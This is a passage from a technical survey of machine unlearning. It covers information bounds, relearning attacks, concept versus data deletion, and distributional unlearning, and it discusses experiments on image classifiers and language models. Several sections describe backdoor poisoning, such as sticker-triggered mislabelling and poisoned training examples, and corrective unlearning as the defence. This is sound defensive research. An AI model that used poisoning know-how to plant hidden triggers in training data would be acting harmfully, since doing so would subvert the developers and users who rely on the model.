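where w′ is the retrained network's weights, h(w) is any adjustment that the company makes before adding noise, Σ describes the noise in each direction, and E averages over seeds. This average is an upper limit because a real attacker usually doesn't know the seed, and knowing it could only help. When the noise on each weight is independent, the contributions add up. A million weights at 0.125 nats each come to 125,000 nats.

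The bound suggests that the company can forget by moving the weights closer to w′ or by adding noise in the directions where the two differ. For a quadratic loss, Golatkar and colleagues derive an adjustment that gives exactly w′, and for a fully trained model it is the same Newton step that Guo and colleagues use. The adjustment worked poorly on deep networks because they could compute only a crude approximation of the Hessian, so for those networks they set h(w) = w and only added noise.

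Noise alone is enough only if w and w′ are already close. To keep them close, Golatkar and colleagues first trained each network on other data and then trained it on the ten classes of interest at a tenth of the learning rate. The runs with and without the forgotten class therefore started from the same weights. The bound does not cover the data from the first stage.

### Where to put the noise

Adding unlimited noise to the weights would satisfy the definition but ruin the classifier. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the retain set plus λ times the remaining divergence. The coefficient λ sets how much extra loss on the retain set they accept to remove each nat of information that an attacker might still extract.

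For a single weight the calculation is short. Let g be the gap, s the variance of the noise and B the curvature of the retained loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves. Noise raises the retained loss by about Bs/2 on average and leaves g²/2s nats. The sum Bs/2 + λg²/2s is smallest when

s = g√(λ/B).

For the same gap, a weight with 100 times the curvature should get noise with a tenth of the variance. Weights that the classifier needs for dogs and cars get little noise, while weights that matter only for horses get a lot. Golatkar and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from the same seed, one of them without any 5s. Some filters were identical in the two networks. Others had specialised in 5s and differed between the networks, and scrubbing destroyed these specialised filters.

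A deep network has too many curvatures to compute exactly, so the method approximates them with the Fisher information. For each weight, this is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A second version, variational forgetting, searches directly for the largest noise that can be added to the weights without raising the loss on the retained data too much.

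### Hiding a class and forgetting it

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of small face photographs of ten celebrities. On each dataset, the network had to forget either one whole class or 100 images from that class (the forget set). Golatkar and colleagues compared their two methods with simpler ones, including negative gradient and "hiding". Negative gradient trains the network to do worse on the forget set. Hiding removes the row of weights that produces the class's score in the last layer and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The table gives the percentage of forget-set images that each network misclassified.

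| Network | CIFAR-10, whole class | Lacuna-10, whole class | CIFAR-10, 100 images | Lacuna-10, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained | 100 | 100 | 19.3 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative gradient | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | 88.1 | 90.2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Hiding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fisher noise | 100 | 100 | 23.3 | 8.0 |
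| Variational noise | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

Hiding a whole class gives the same 100% error on that class as retraining without it. Both networks also make no errors on the CIFAR-10 retain set, and their error rates on new photographs are 21.0% and 21.1%. A verifier who checked only accuracy would accept the hidden class as forgotten, although all the layers that learned to recognise it are still in place.

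When 100 images of a class are withdrawn, the error rate does reveal hiding. The retrained networks still learn the class from its other images and misclassify only 15.3% and 19.3% of the withdrawn ones, so an error rate of 100% is far too high to match them. The same would be true of the photographer's 100 pictures.

Golatkar and colleagues measured relearning time to test whether information about a whole class had been removed from a network or only hidden. They trained each altered network again on the full dataset, including the forget set, and counted the passes through the data until the loss fell below a fixed threshold. Networks altered by the simpler methods all relearned quickly. Those scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time taken by a network that had never seen the data.

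Quick recovery is a good sign that something remained, provided the retrained network recovers more slowly under the same settings. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that nothing did, because a damaged network may also be slow to learn. Both noise methods did some damage. After forgetting the CIFAR-10 class, the networks misclassified 2.3% to 2.6% of the retain set, compared with none after retraining. After forgetting 100 images, they misclassified 8.0% to 8.8%, probably because they used the same weights to classify those images and the rest of the class.

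### What a bound of 371,500 nats certifies

Golatkar and colleagues also computed their bound for the two noise methods. On a linear classifier with few weights, less than 1 nat remained after scrubbing. For the whole CIFAR-10 class, the bound was 371,500 nats with variational noise and 458,100 with Fisher noise, and the Fisher figure had a standard deviation of 172,200 over three seeds. For the Lacuna-10 class, the bound was 12,000 to 13,200 nats.

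Whether a network was trained on horses is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. A bound in the hundreds of thousands of nats therefore can't rule out an attacker who answers it with certainty, but it does limit how much the weights could store. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, with three colours at eight bits each, or about 17,000 nats. The bound allows for 22 to 27 such pictures out of the 5,000 in the class. It certifies at most that the network hasn't stored the entire class pixel for pixel, which few people would have suspected.

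The true amount may be far smaller than the bound, which adds up every small difference between two long lists of weights, whether or not anyone could use it. The bound also allows for an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible run. Golatkar and colleagues see this as a drawback of their approach and suggest limiting f to functions that a realistic attacker could compute. Such a bound would be easier to meet but would no longer cover unforeseen attacks.

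Computing the bound also requires w′, the weights of the retrained network. A provider that had those weights could use the retrained network itself, so the bound is more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a provider who wants to avoid retraining. An outside verifier would need both networks to check the figure.

### How a clumsy method makes the photographs stand out

Golatkar and colleagues also found the Streisand effect when they compared the networks' confidence, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when a network assigns one class a probability of 100% and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. With ten classes, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

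The original network was very confident on the forget set, as it was on all its training data. A retrained network was less confident, and the networks scrubbed with noise came closer to its level of confidence. Training with random labels left nearly all the forgotten images close to maximum entropy, far above the entropy of a network's predictions on images it has never seen. An attacker with candidate photographs could sort them by entropy and pick out the withdrawn ones from the top, so such a network can reveal more about who asked to be forgotten than the original did.

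### Recovery without the forgotten photographs

Relearning time is hard to interpret as a test because the tester trains on the forgotten data, so some of the recovery is ordinary learning. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning attacks on image classifiers with this problem in mind. In their strictest version, the attacker trains the unlearned network only on the retain set.

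If the company removes 500 ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, a retrained network still labels nearly all of them correctly, so it has no lost accuracy to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used the 500 least typical aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the class, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. The retrained network labelled just under half of them correctly. Ten more passes through the retain set hardly changed its accuracy.

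Several unlearning methods had lowered the original network's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to about the same level, around 50%. After the same ten passes, it rose to nearly 100%. This happened with random relabelling, with SCRUB, which pushes the network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, and with Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its representations. The attacker had shown the network none of the forgotten pictures, and the retrained network didn't improve, so the information must have survived unlearning.

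Membership inference had shown little sign of this remaining information. A simple attack was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB network and 52.2% on the retrained one, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was random relabelling, where the attack was right 94.8% of the time because relabelling had made the forgotten pictures stand out. A stronger attack, such as the per-example one that Hayes and colleagues used, might have found more.

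The network also recovered less of what it had forgotten when Siddiqui and colleagues retrained it on test images it had never seen instead of on the retain set. They ran each experiment only once, reasoning that the differences were already large.

### Distance and connectivity as predictors

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for a property of the weights that would predict recovery without running an attack. The simplest candidate is the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Methods that changed the weights only a little, including SCRUB and random relabelling, were the easiest to reverse, and methods that changed them more were generally harder to reverse.

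The other candidate was linear mode connectivity. The tester builds networks along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones and measures the accuracy of each. The two endpoints are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way, and separated by a barrier if it collapses in between. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks with stronger linear connectivity reached their answers in more similar ways. The SCRUB network was linearly connected to the original, but a barrier separated the original from the retrained network.

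Distance predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did. One method deliberately created a barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further. However, it did resist well on CIFAR-100.

The finding led to a simple method called weight distortion, which adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. After one pass of this training, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes was 43.5%, and the attack raised it to only 61.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, needed 100 passes to reach 41.8%, and the attack raised that to 66.1%. Weight distortion was less accurate on new photographs, at 90.1% after the attack compared with 92.8% for fine-tuning. In general, the methods most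 resistant to the attack had the lowest test accuracy. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related method that repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones, moving the network back towards an untrained state.

Neither predictor works as a definition of forgetting. In the networks that Golatkar and colleagues trained, the original and retrained weights were close together, and the loss along the line between them was almost flat. By the standards of "From Dormant to Deleted", even those retrained networks would be suspected of not having forgotten. The likely reason is that the original and retrained networks shared a first stage of training, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues trained theirs from random weights for 300 passes. A distance is hard to interpret unless we know how far retraining would have moved the same network.

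A provider can also move the weights as far as it likes by adding noise, and a badly damaged network would score very well. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the distance criterion on language models, where relearning attacks are also common. They left out the models that had collapsed and ranked the other 30 by distance and by how much forgotten material came back. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean perfect prediction, and only −0.10 without the models made by their own method. Two methods moved a small Llama model by almost the same distance, 0.75 and 0.77, yet its score on the forgotten material rose by 0.12 after one and by 0.42 after the other.

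Chen and colleagues got −0.78 with a measure of which weights had moved. The measure is high when the changes fall on weights that are active for the forget set and mostly inactive for the retain set. Where the changes fall matters because the gradient that adjusts a weight is multiplied by the activation coming into it. If the retained examples leave that input near zero, training on them can't restore the weight. An attacker who also has some of the forgotten data can restore it more easily. A provider who showed the right weights in the right places would still not have proved deletion, because training on different data can lead to the same weights.

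### Recovering a whole class through the last layer

When the company removes only some of the aeroplanes, the attack with retained photographs works because the remaining aeroplanes keep the label "aeroplane" in use. When it removes every horse, no retained photograph has the label "horse", so further training on those photographs does not train the network to use that label. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes a way to attempt relearning in this case without training on any photographs.

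Their test works on representations and changes only the last layer. The tester draws random vectors, feeds them to that layer as if they were representations of photographs, and sorts them by the class it assigns. The vectors it classifies most confidently keep their labels. Those it classifies least confidently, which lie near the boundaries between classes, get the label "horse", though they don't have to resemble horses. The tester then trains the last layer on all these vectors and tests the network on real photographs. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a first training step helps if the average of the relabelled vectors points sufficiently in the same direction as the average representation of a real horse.

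Several recent unlearning methods failed this test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The networks recognised much of the deleted class again while keeping most of their accuracy on the others. But a network retrained without the class may also learn to recognise it, since features learned from dogs and deer could be enough to distinguish horses. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's score from the unlearned network's, and for some methods the difference was still positive. Only this excess is evidence that training on the class left a trace. The relearning step needs only the released weights and the name of the class, but a verifier also needs real labelled photographs to measure how much of the class has come back, and a retrained network to measure the excess.

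## Defining a concept by all the training examples that show it

Triantafillou and colleagues define concept removal by comparison with a model trained without any of the examples that show the concept. A provider may not know which examples those are. Suppose a company has to remove the concept of police uniforms, which appear in 1,200 of its 60,000 photographs. No label marks these photographs, and the staff have found 300 of them. The definition still requires a comparison model trained without any of the 1,200.

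Let D be the training data, S_full the set of all examples in D that show the concept, and S the examples that the user supplies, all of which belong to S_full. A is the training algorithm and U is the unlearning method. U removes the concept if

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D without S_full).

For data deletion, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, the right-hand side is A(D without S). In both tasks the method starts from the same model and the same 300 photographs, and only the comparison model differs. If the staff find all 1,200 photographs, the tasks become identical. The definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify the measure of indistinguishability, which could be an (ε, δ) bound or a divergence.

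A method that satisfies this definition has to generalise from the 300 photographs to the other 900, but the 300 don't determine the concept. They could be examples of police uniforms, uniforms in general, or people at work. Each concept has a different S_full and so a different comparison model. U receives the same inputs whichever concept the user has in mind, so its results can't match all the comparison models unless those match each other. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete S doesn't uniquely specify the concept. The user has to supply the missing information another way, such as in a written description, or the method has to guess it.

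### When deleting an example changes almost nothing

Deletion and concept removal differ most for examples with a low memorisation score, which a model labels correctly almost as often without training on them as with it. Suppose models label one of the photographer's horse pictures correctly 99% of the time when trained with it and 97% when trained without it, giving a score of 0.02. To delete the picture, the company only has to lower the probability of a correct answer from 99% to 97%, and leaving the model unchanged would come close, but to remove the whole horse class it has to lower the probability to zero.

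The picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair is the opposite case. If its two probabilities are 95% and 1%, the score is 0.94. Deletion then has to change the model's answer to this picture, but its answers to other pictures of cats and chairs should stay the same. If the company used the same picture as a sample of the concept "cat", the model would have to stop recognising all the other cats too.

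Cross-influence measures an example's effect on how the model labels other pictures. It is the same difference in probability as the memorisation score, except that the model labels a different example from the one left out. The mislabelled cat has a high memorisation score and probably low cross-influence. Concept removal has to undo the cross-influence of all the examples in S_full.

Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that a provider can delete a forget set of examples with very low scores by leaving the model as it is. This is right for one horse, and probably for a hundred of the 6,000, but not for all of them. Each horse has a score near zero because the model can learn to recognise it from the other 5,999. A model retrained without any of the 6,000 can't recognise them, even though every score was low.

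Models trained with differential privacy show the same gap between the two tasks. With ε = 0.1, such a model already meets the deletion requirement for any single record, so the company does not need to change it. For k records, the standard bound rises to kε. For the 300 photographs of uniforms, this is 30, which guarantees practically nothing. The model may also recognise uniforms very well, because differential privacy limits what it learns from any one photograph but allows it to learn what 1,200 of them have in common.

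### Corrupted data that nobody has fully found

Developers may also have an incomplete list when someone has tampered with their training data. An attacker might add photographs that show a small sticker and are labelled "car", so that the trained model calls anything with the sticker a car. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out that developers who train on very large datasets can hope to identify only a fraction of the manipulated examples. They call it corrective unlearning to remove the damage when only some of those examples are known.

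*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the share of manipulated examples that the developer has identified. The task gets harder as γ falls. If the attacker planted 500 photographs and the developer finds 50, γ is 0.1, and retraining without those 50 leaves 450 in the data. The retrained model would probably still respond to the sticker, so it can't serve as the standard. The developer wants the model to give correct answers on pictures with stickers, and doesn't need to guarantee the privacy of the planted photographs.

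Goel and colleagues found that methods designed for data deletion failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data. Triantafillou and colleagues call this catastrophic failure and use it as evidence that the two tasks need different methods. They also cite *Redirection for Erasing Memory* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), which examined how the outcome depends on the statistical regularity of the corruption. A sticker that always appears in the same corner is very regular, so a method could in principle learn the pattern from 50 of 500 corrupted examples and remove its effect everywhere. Random labelling errors share no such pattern, so finding 50 of them doesn't help identify the other 450.

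The developer can also try to find the examples missing from the list. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from one or more examples on which the trained model behaves abnormally. It traces the error back to the poisoned data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Retraining without the traced data eliminated several kinds of poisoning, and the method outperformed five other detection algorithms. Once the examples are found, the problem is data deletion again. The method suits poisoning because the attack causes an error that can be traced, but recognising uniforms isn't an error, so there would be nothing to trace.

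### The same photographs, four different requests

Researchers can measure how well a method generalises if they know the full set of examples that show a concept and reveal only some of them to the method. Zhu, Han and colleagues did this with image classes in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024), which ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published in 2026. They distinguish the labels of the photographs listed for forgetting, the labels the model can output, and the labels of the concept to forget. In most earlier work all three were the same.

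CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, divided into 20 groups. The group "people" contains babies, boys, girls, men and women. In every experiment in the table, the unlearning method received the photographs of boys and girls. The model had learned either the 100 classes or only the 20 groups, and the request was to forget either boys and girls or all people. The comparison model was trained without any example of the concept, the standard Triantafillou and colleagues later put into their definition. The last three columns, taken from the 2024 version of the paper, give the percentage of the concept's photographs that each model classified correctly.

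| Case | Model's labels | Concept to forget | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes | boys and girls | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Target mismatch | 100 classes | people | 0 | 58.2 | 21.4 |
| Model mismatch | 20 groups | boys and girls | 88.2 | 92.7 | 6.8 |
| Data mismatch | 20 groups | people | 0 | 82.6 | 6.0 |

In the first case, both methods come close to retraining. In the second, fine-tuning leaves an accuracy of 58.2% on people. Three of the five classes were unlisted, so a method that made the model forget only boys and girls would score about 60%. Fine-tuning was almost bound to give this result, because it continued to train the model on babies, men and women. A verifier who tested only the listed photographs would have found almost nothing of the concept left. Gradient ascent also reduced the model's accuracy on the unlisted classes,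 but not to zero.

The last two rows show that the listed photographs don't determine the concept. In both, gradient ascent started from the same kind of model and the same photographs, and it produced an accuracy of 6% to 7%. That is close to correct if the request was to forget people, but far too low if it was to forget only boys and girls, because a model that has learned the group "people" from babies, men and women also puts 88.2% of boys and girls in that group. A test that rewarded low accuracy would rate gradient ascent better in both cases.

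Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between representations. In the model they trained on groups, the representations of boys and girls were close to those of other people, so an update that damaged one set also damaged the other. In the model trained on 100 classes, the representations were further apart and the damage spread less. Their method, TARF, builds on this. It first applies gradient ascent to the listed photographs and checks which other classes also lose accuracy. It treats the most affected classes as part of the concept, then trains on the remaining classes while gradually weakening the ascent. The final phase is only ordinary training on those remaining classes.

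TARF was also tested on six harder combinations on CIFAR-100. Its results differed from those of the retrained model by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, averaged over four measures of accuracy and membership inference, compared with 5.6 to 37.2 points for gradient ascent. In one combination, the concept covered seven classes, but only two were listed for the method. Accuracy on the concept was still 67.5% after fine-tuning and 38.0% after gradient ascent, but zero after TARF. When three classes were listed, accuracy after gradient ascent was 32.2%. If gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the listed classes to about zero both times, accuracy on the unlisted ones was roughly 53% with two listed and 56% with three. The longer list did not help gradient ascent generalise in this experiment, though the unlisted classes also differed between the two versions.

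TARF does so well partly because Zhu and colleagues assume that, when the concept is wider than the listed classes, the provider knows how many unlisted classes belong to it. The main version also selects whole classes, so it could find "woman" but not the 900 unlisted photographs of uniforms, which are spread over several labels. A second version selects individual images. Zhu and colleagues used it to remove the tench, a fish, from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and their evidence is a set of sample pictures. They tested the classifiers by measuring accuracy and running a simple membership inference attack, so a relearning test might still recover what TARF appears to have removed.

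### Concepts with no full set, and facts that survive its removal

The definition depends on S_full, which may be impossible to list. Triantafillou and colleagues concede this, and add that researchers working on large language models often have no control over the original training data. The forget set they use may never have been part of that data. If S_full can't be listed, neither the provider nor a verifier can train the comparison model, and the definition only describes the goal.

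For some abilities, the set of training examples that show them is too broad to be useful. An image classifier learns to detect edges from practically every photograph in its training data. If S_full is the whole training set, the comparison model is an untrained network, which lacks every other learned ability too. Triantafillou and colleagues leave such general abilities out of their definition.

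Even a complete list of examples doesn't guarantee that the concept will be gone. In the table, a model trained without the boys or girls still put most of them in the right group. Whether that counts as remaining knowledge depends on the purpose of the request. If a parent wanted the model to stop recognising children as people, retraining it without those examples would not be enough.

Text gives a model many more ways to recover a deleted fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that a retrained language model can still answer questions about a deleted document if the same information appears in duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources. They cite Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) for this point. A provider that removes all of S_full also removes the paraphrases, if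 it can find them. But the model may still be able to infer the deleted fact from other facts that nobody thought of as examples of it.

### The case for calling only deletion "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set F, judged against a model retrained on D without F. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining". Yoon and colleagues prefer words such as suppression, editing or alignment for most of what Triantafillou and colleagues call "unlearning". Readers who see "unlearning" in a paper therefore have to check which comparison model it refers to, if any.

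Their main example concerns facts that entail one another. Suppose a provider has to make a language model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The provider must then decide whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, since anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris can work out the first fact from that statement. If the provider removes those statements too, it has to decide about the next related fact, and the training data doesn't determine where to stop. A request to forget how to make bombs raises the same problem, because it might cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

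Yoon and colleagues accept that this makes F hard to list, but they don't regard that as the core problem. They think someone who asks for such forgetting is stating a policy for what the model should and shouldn't do, and that different providers can reasonably choose different policies.

The argument is convincing for facts and dangerous knowledge. It is weaker for planted corruption, because whether the attacker tampered with a photograph doesn't depend on anyone's policy. Classes are in between. CIFAR-10 has no official groups of classes, so Zhu and colleagues made their own when they repeated their experiments on it. Their "vehicle" group contained cars and trucks, while aeroplanes were grouped with birds and ships with horses. Another team could have grouped the classes differently and obtained a different comparison model.

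But a provider can also fix its policy before the test by writing down which sentences count as stating that Paris is the capital. Once it has found all of them, the set is precisely specified, and retraining without it gives a comparison model that meets Yoon and colleagues' standard. The only remaining disagreement is that Triantafillou and colleagues want methods that can reach the same result after seeing only part of the set.

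Yoon and colleagues also show that deletion can require removing a skill as well as the examples it came from. They imagine a company that trained its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model and now has to delete that material. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions but keeps the skill it gained from them, which they call a derived capability, the deletion has failed, unless a model retrained without the material has the same skill. A horse picture with a score of 0.02 leaves no such skill behind, but a large and distinctive forget set can, and deleting it then requires a large change to the model.

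Poisoning is another of their examples, since an attacker wants the model to acquire a behaviour, whether or not it memorises the poisoned examples. They cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and existing methods often still failed to remove the behaviour. This complicates the evidence on partial lists, because a method may fail even when the list is complete. When a method fails with 50 of 500 planted photographs, a researcher should also run it with all 500 before attributing the failure to the missing 450.

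### What a verifier can test under each definition

Under the deletion definition, a verifier who has the training data and the list can train the comparison model without deciding what a uniform is. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the unlearned model with this retrained one on their probabilities and on their performance on new tasks that use the same skill. They also recommend checking whether further training brings back more in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. If retraining costs too much, they accept a substitute that the provider describes openly, such as the last version of the model saved before F entered training. An unlearned model that still recognises uniforms should pass all of these tests, because the retrained model recognises them too.

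Under the concept definition, the 900 photographs that were never given to the method can serve as a forget set for testing whether the model has forgotten uniforms. If the unlearned model performs better on them than the comparison model does, the method hasn't generalised far enough, and if it performs worse, the method has gone too far. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest applying membership inference to such unlisted examples, because an attack that fails on the listed ones can still detect that the model was trained on the others.

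The test's accuracy depends on how complete the verifier's own list is. If the verifier finds 1,100 of the 1,200 photographs, its comparison model will have learned about uniforms from the other 100, and a method that leaves the same amount of knowledge behind will pass. The test is therefore most reliable where labels identify the concept or researchers added it to the data themselves, but those are also the cases where a provider least needs a method that works from a partial list.

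A verifier can test a policy without a comparison model by choosing a set of prompts and counting how often the model gives a forbidden answer, as benchmarks of hazardous knowledge in language models do. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the provider only has to prevent disclosure. But a model that has learned to refuse can get the same score as one that never learned the answer, so the verifier can't distinguish the two from the count alone.

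## Defining a concept as a probability distribution

A company that can't list every photograph of a police uniform may still have enough of them to estimate what such photographs are generally like. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, build a definition on this kind of estimate. They treat the unwanted domain as a probability distribution p₁, from which each unwanted example is a random draw, and the domain to keep as another distribution, p₂. The provider deletes some of the training examples, and the rest follow an edited distribution p. The edited data meet the definition if

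KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α (removal), and

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε (preservation).

The edited data must diverge by at least α nats from the unwanted domain and by at most ε nats from the domain to keep. (This ε bounds a divergence and is unrelated to the ε of certified removal.) Data deletion starts from a given forget set, whereas Allouah and colleagues study which examples a provider should delete and how few deletions are enough.

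The uniforms illustrate the removal condition. Suppose no photograph could belong to both domains. KL(p₁ ‖ p) is then −ln(s), where s is the share of uniforms in the data. With 1,200 uniforms among 60,000 photographs, the divergence is 3.9 nats before any deletion. Deleting 600 of them raises it to 4.6, and deleting all but one raises it to 11.0. A rare domain's divergence is high even before deletion, so α means little unless the provider also reports the starting value.

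The provider also needs clean samples of both domains. If the company's staff have found only 300 of the uniforms and treat everything else as the domain to keep, p₂ contains the other 900. Deleting the 300 then gives perfect preservation and 4.2 nats of removal, even though three-quarters of the uniforms are still in the data.

### The frontier for two bell curves

When both domains are Gaussian with the same variance, Allouah and colleagues can calculate exactly which pairs of α and ε are possible. For example, suppose the variance is 1, the unwanted mean is 0 and the wanted mean is 2. The divergence between two Gaussians with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. If the edited data also have variance 1 and their mean is m, the removal divergence is m²/2 and the preservation divergence is (2 − m)²/2.

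| Edited mean | Removal (higher is better) | Preservation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.125 |

A provider free to choose would never pick a mean between 0 and 2, such as 1.5, because a mean of 2 is better in both columns. Above 2, more removal comes with less preservation.

To find the cost, fix a removal level α above 2. The edited mean must then lie at least √(2α) from 0, and the closest such point to the wanted mean is √(2α) itself. The smallest possible ε is therefore

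(√(2α) − 2)² / 2 = (√α − √2)².

The 2 under the last root is KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the divergence between the two original domains. In general,

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁ ‖ p₂).

For α = 3.125 this gives 0.125, as in the table. The curve is called the Pareto frontier because, at any point on it, improving one of the two values worsens the other. Allouah and colleagues prove that it has the same form for Gaussians in many dimensions. They also derive a frontier for exponential families, a large group of standard distributions, though it usually has no simple formula.

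### Further from the concept than data that never contained it

A dataset that never contained the unwanted domain has a mean of 2 and a removal score of 2. An edited dataset with a mean of 2.5 scores 3.125, so by this criterion editing can remove the domain more completely than never including it.

Under a definition based on retraining, overshooting is a mistake, and it can reveal the deletion through the Streisand effect. The criterion is therefore faulty for privacy requests. A provider could repair it by requiring KL(p₁ ‖ p) to be close to KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) instead of just large. The preservation condition already partly limits overshooting, because an ε of 0.125 keeps the edited mean between 1.5 and 2.5, and an ε of zero forces p to equal p₂.

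For toxic language, the overshoot may be welcome. A provider might prefer training data that lean away from abuse, even if some ordinary conversation is lost. But to reach a mean of 2.5 by deletion alone, the provider would also have to delete the wanted examples that most resemble the unwanted ones. In the uniforms example, these could include photographs of firefighters and security guards.

### Choosing which examples to delete

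Allouah and colleagues compare two ways of deleting unwanted examples. Random removal chooses them at random, while selective removal deletes the ones furthest from the mean of the wanted examples. In the Gaussian case, the provider then fits a new curve to the remaining examples.

In a test with 1,000 samples from each domain and means 0.5 apart, random removal had to delete 65% of the unwanted samples to achieve half the removal that deleting all of them would give. Selective removal had to delete 18%. The 18% furthest from the wanted mean are mostly on the side facing away from it, so deleting them raises the average of the remaining unwanted samples from 0 to about 0.23. With means 5 apart, the figures were 65% and 50%. Selection helps less there because the half that remains averages only about 0.8, still far from the wanted mean of 5.

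According to the theory, selective removal also requires fewer deletions than random removal. In a simplified form that omits constants and assumes similar domains, random removal has to delete a share 1 − √ε of the unwanted samples to achieve preservation ε, while selective removal has to delete a share 1 − ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these shares are 90% and 68%.

The saving from selective removal, 18% against 65%, depends on how the experiment measures divergence. The fitted curve has a fixed width, so it describes the data only by their mean. Selective removal leaves 820 of the 1,000 unwanted samples in the dataset, and a neural network trained on them could learn much more than their mean.

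### Comments, messages and cats

In the experiments on real data, Allouah and colleagues avoided this weakness by training a new model on each edited dataset and testing it on the unwanted domain. The table gives the share of unwanted examples they had to delete to halve the model's original score on that domain. The score was accuracy for the cats and recall for the two text datasets. Recall is the share that a classifier catches of the messages it should catch.

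| Dataset | Unwanted domain | Random removal | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | comments with any of five swear words | 100% | 85% |
| SMS messages | spam | 90% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | cats | 80% | 50% |

Profane comments made up 8.6% of the Jigsaw training data. The classifier's recall on them stayed near 0.88 until a very large share of them was deleted. Deleting 80% of them using the best selection rule lowered recall by almost 20 percentage points, while random deletion lowered it to about 0.7 only after 95% were removed. The classifier's score on the other comments hardly changed when up to 60% of the profane comments were deleted, but it dropped sharply when all of them were, because they had helped the model learn to recognize toxicity.

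For the text messages, using the best rule to select 70% of the spam for deletion reduced recall to 0.60, while random deletion had to remove 90% to reduce it as much. For the cats, Allouah and colleagues measured distances between representations from an already trained network, then trained a new network for ten passes over the data. Its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at around 82%.

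The selective column shows whichever rule did best on each dataset, so it slightly overstates the benefit of selection. The winning rules prioritised examples that were both far from the wanted data and typical of the unwanted data. The rule closest to the one in the theorems, which uses only distance from the wanted data, saved fewer deletions. On the cat data, random removal needed 1.3 times as many deletions as this rule and 1.6 times as many as the winning rule.

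Halving the score is also much easier than reducing it to zero, which is what a network retrained without any cats would score. Selective removal still leaves half of the cat photographs in the training set. The experiments therefore show that careful selection weakens a domain with fewer deletions, but not that any real dataset met a stated α and ε. This is because Allouah and colleagues report recall and accuracy for the real datasets instead of divergences, which are hard to estimate for images and text.

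*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, the version that ICLR published in 2026, reports 15–82% less deletion than removing the whole domain. The 2025 version reported 15–72% less than random removal. The 82% figure fits the simulated case in which selective removal deleted 18%, but it compares unequal results because removing the whole domain cuts the score by far more than half.

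### The errors of the best possible test

KL divergence summarizes the difference between two distributions as one average. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace it with a curve that describes how well a test can decide whether a single example came from the edited data or the unwanted domain. A false alarm occurs when the test assigns an example from the edited data to the unwanted domain, and a miss occurs when it does the reverse. The trade-off function T(p, p₁) gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve at each permitted false-alarm rate. A low curve means the two distributions are easy to tell apart.

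For two Gaussians of equal variance, the best test is a cut-off. If both have variance 1, with an edited mean of 2 and an unwanted mean of 0, a cut-off at 0.355 gives false alarms on 5% of the edited examples and misses 36% of the unwanted ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the test misses 20% if the edited mean is 2.5, 56% if it is 1.5, and 95% if the two distributions are identical.

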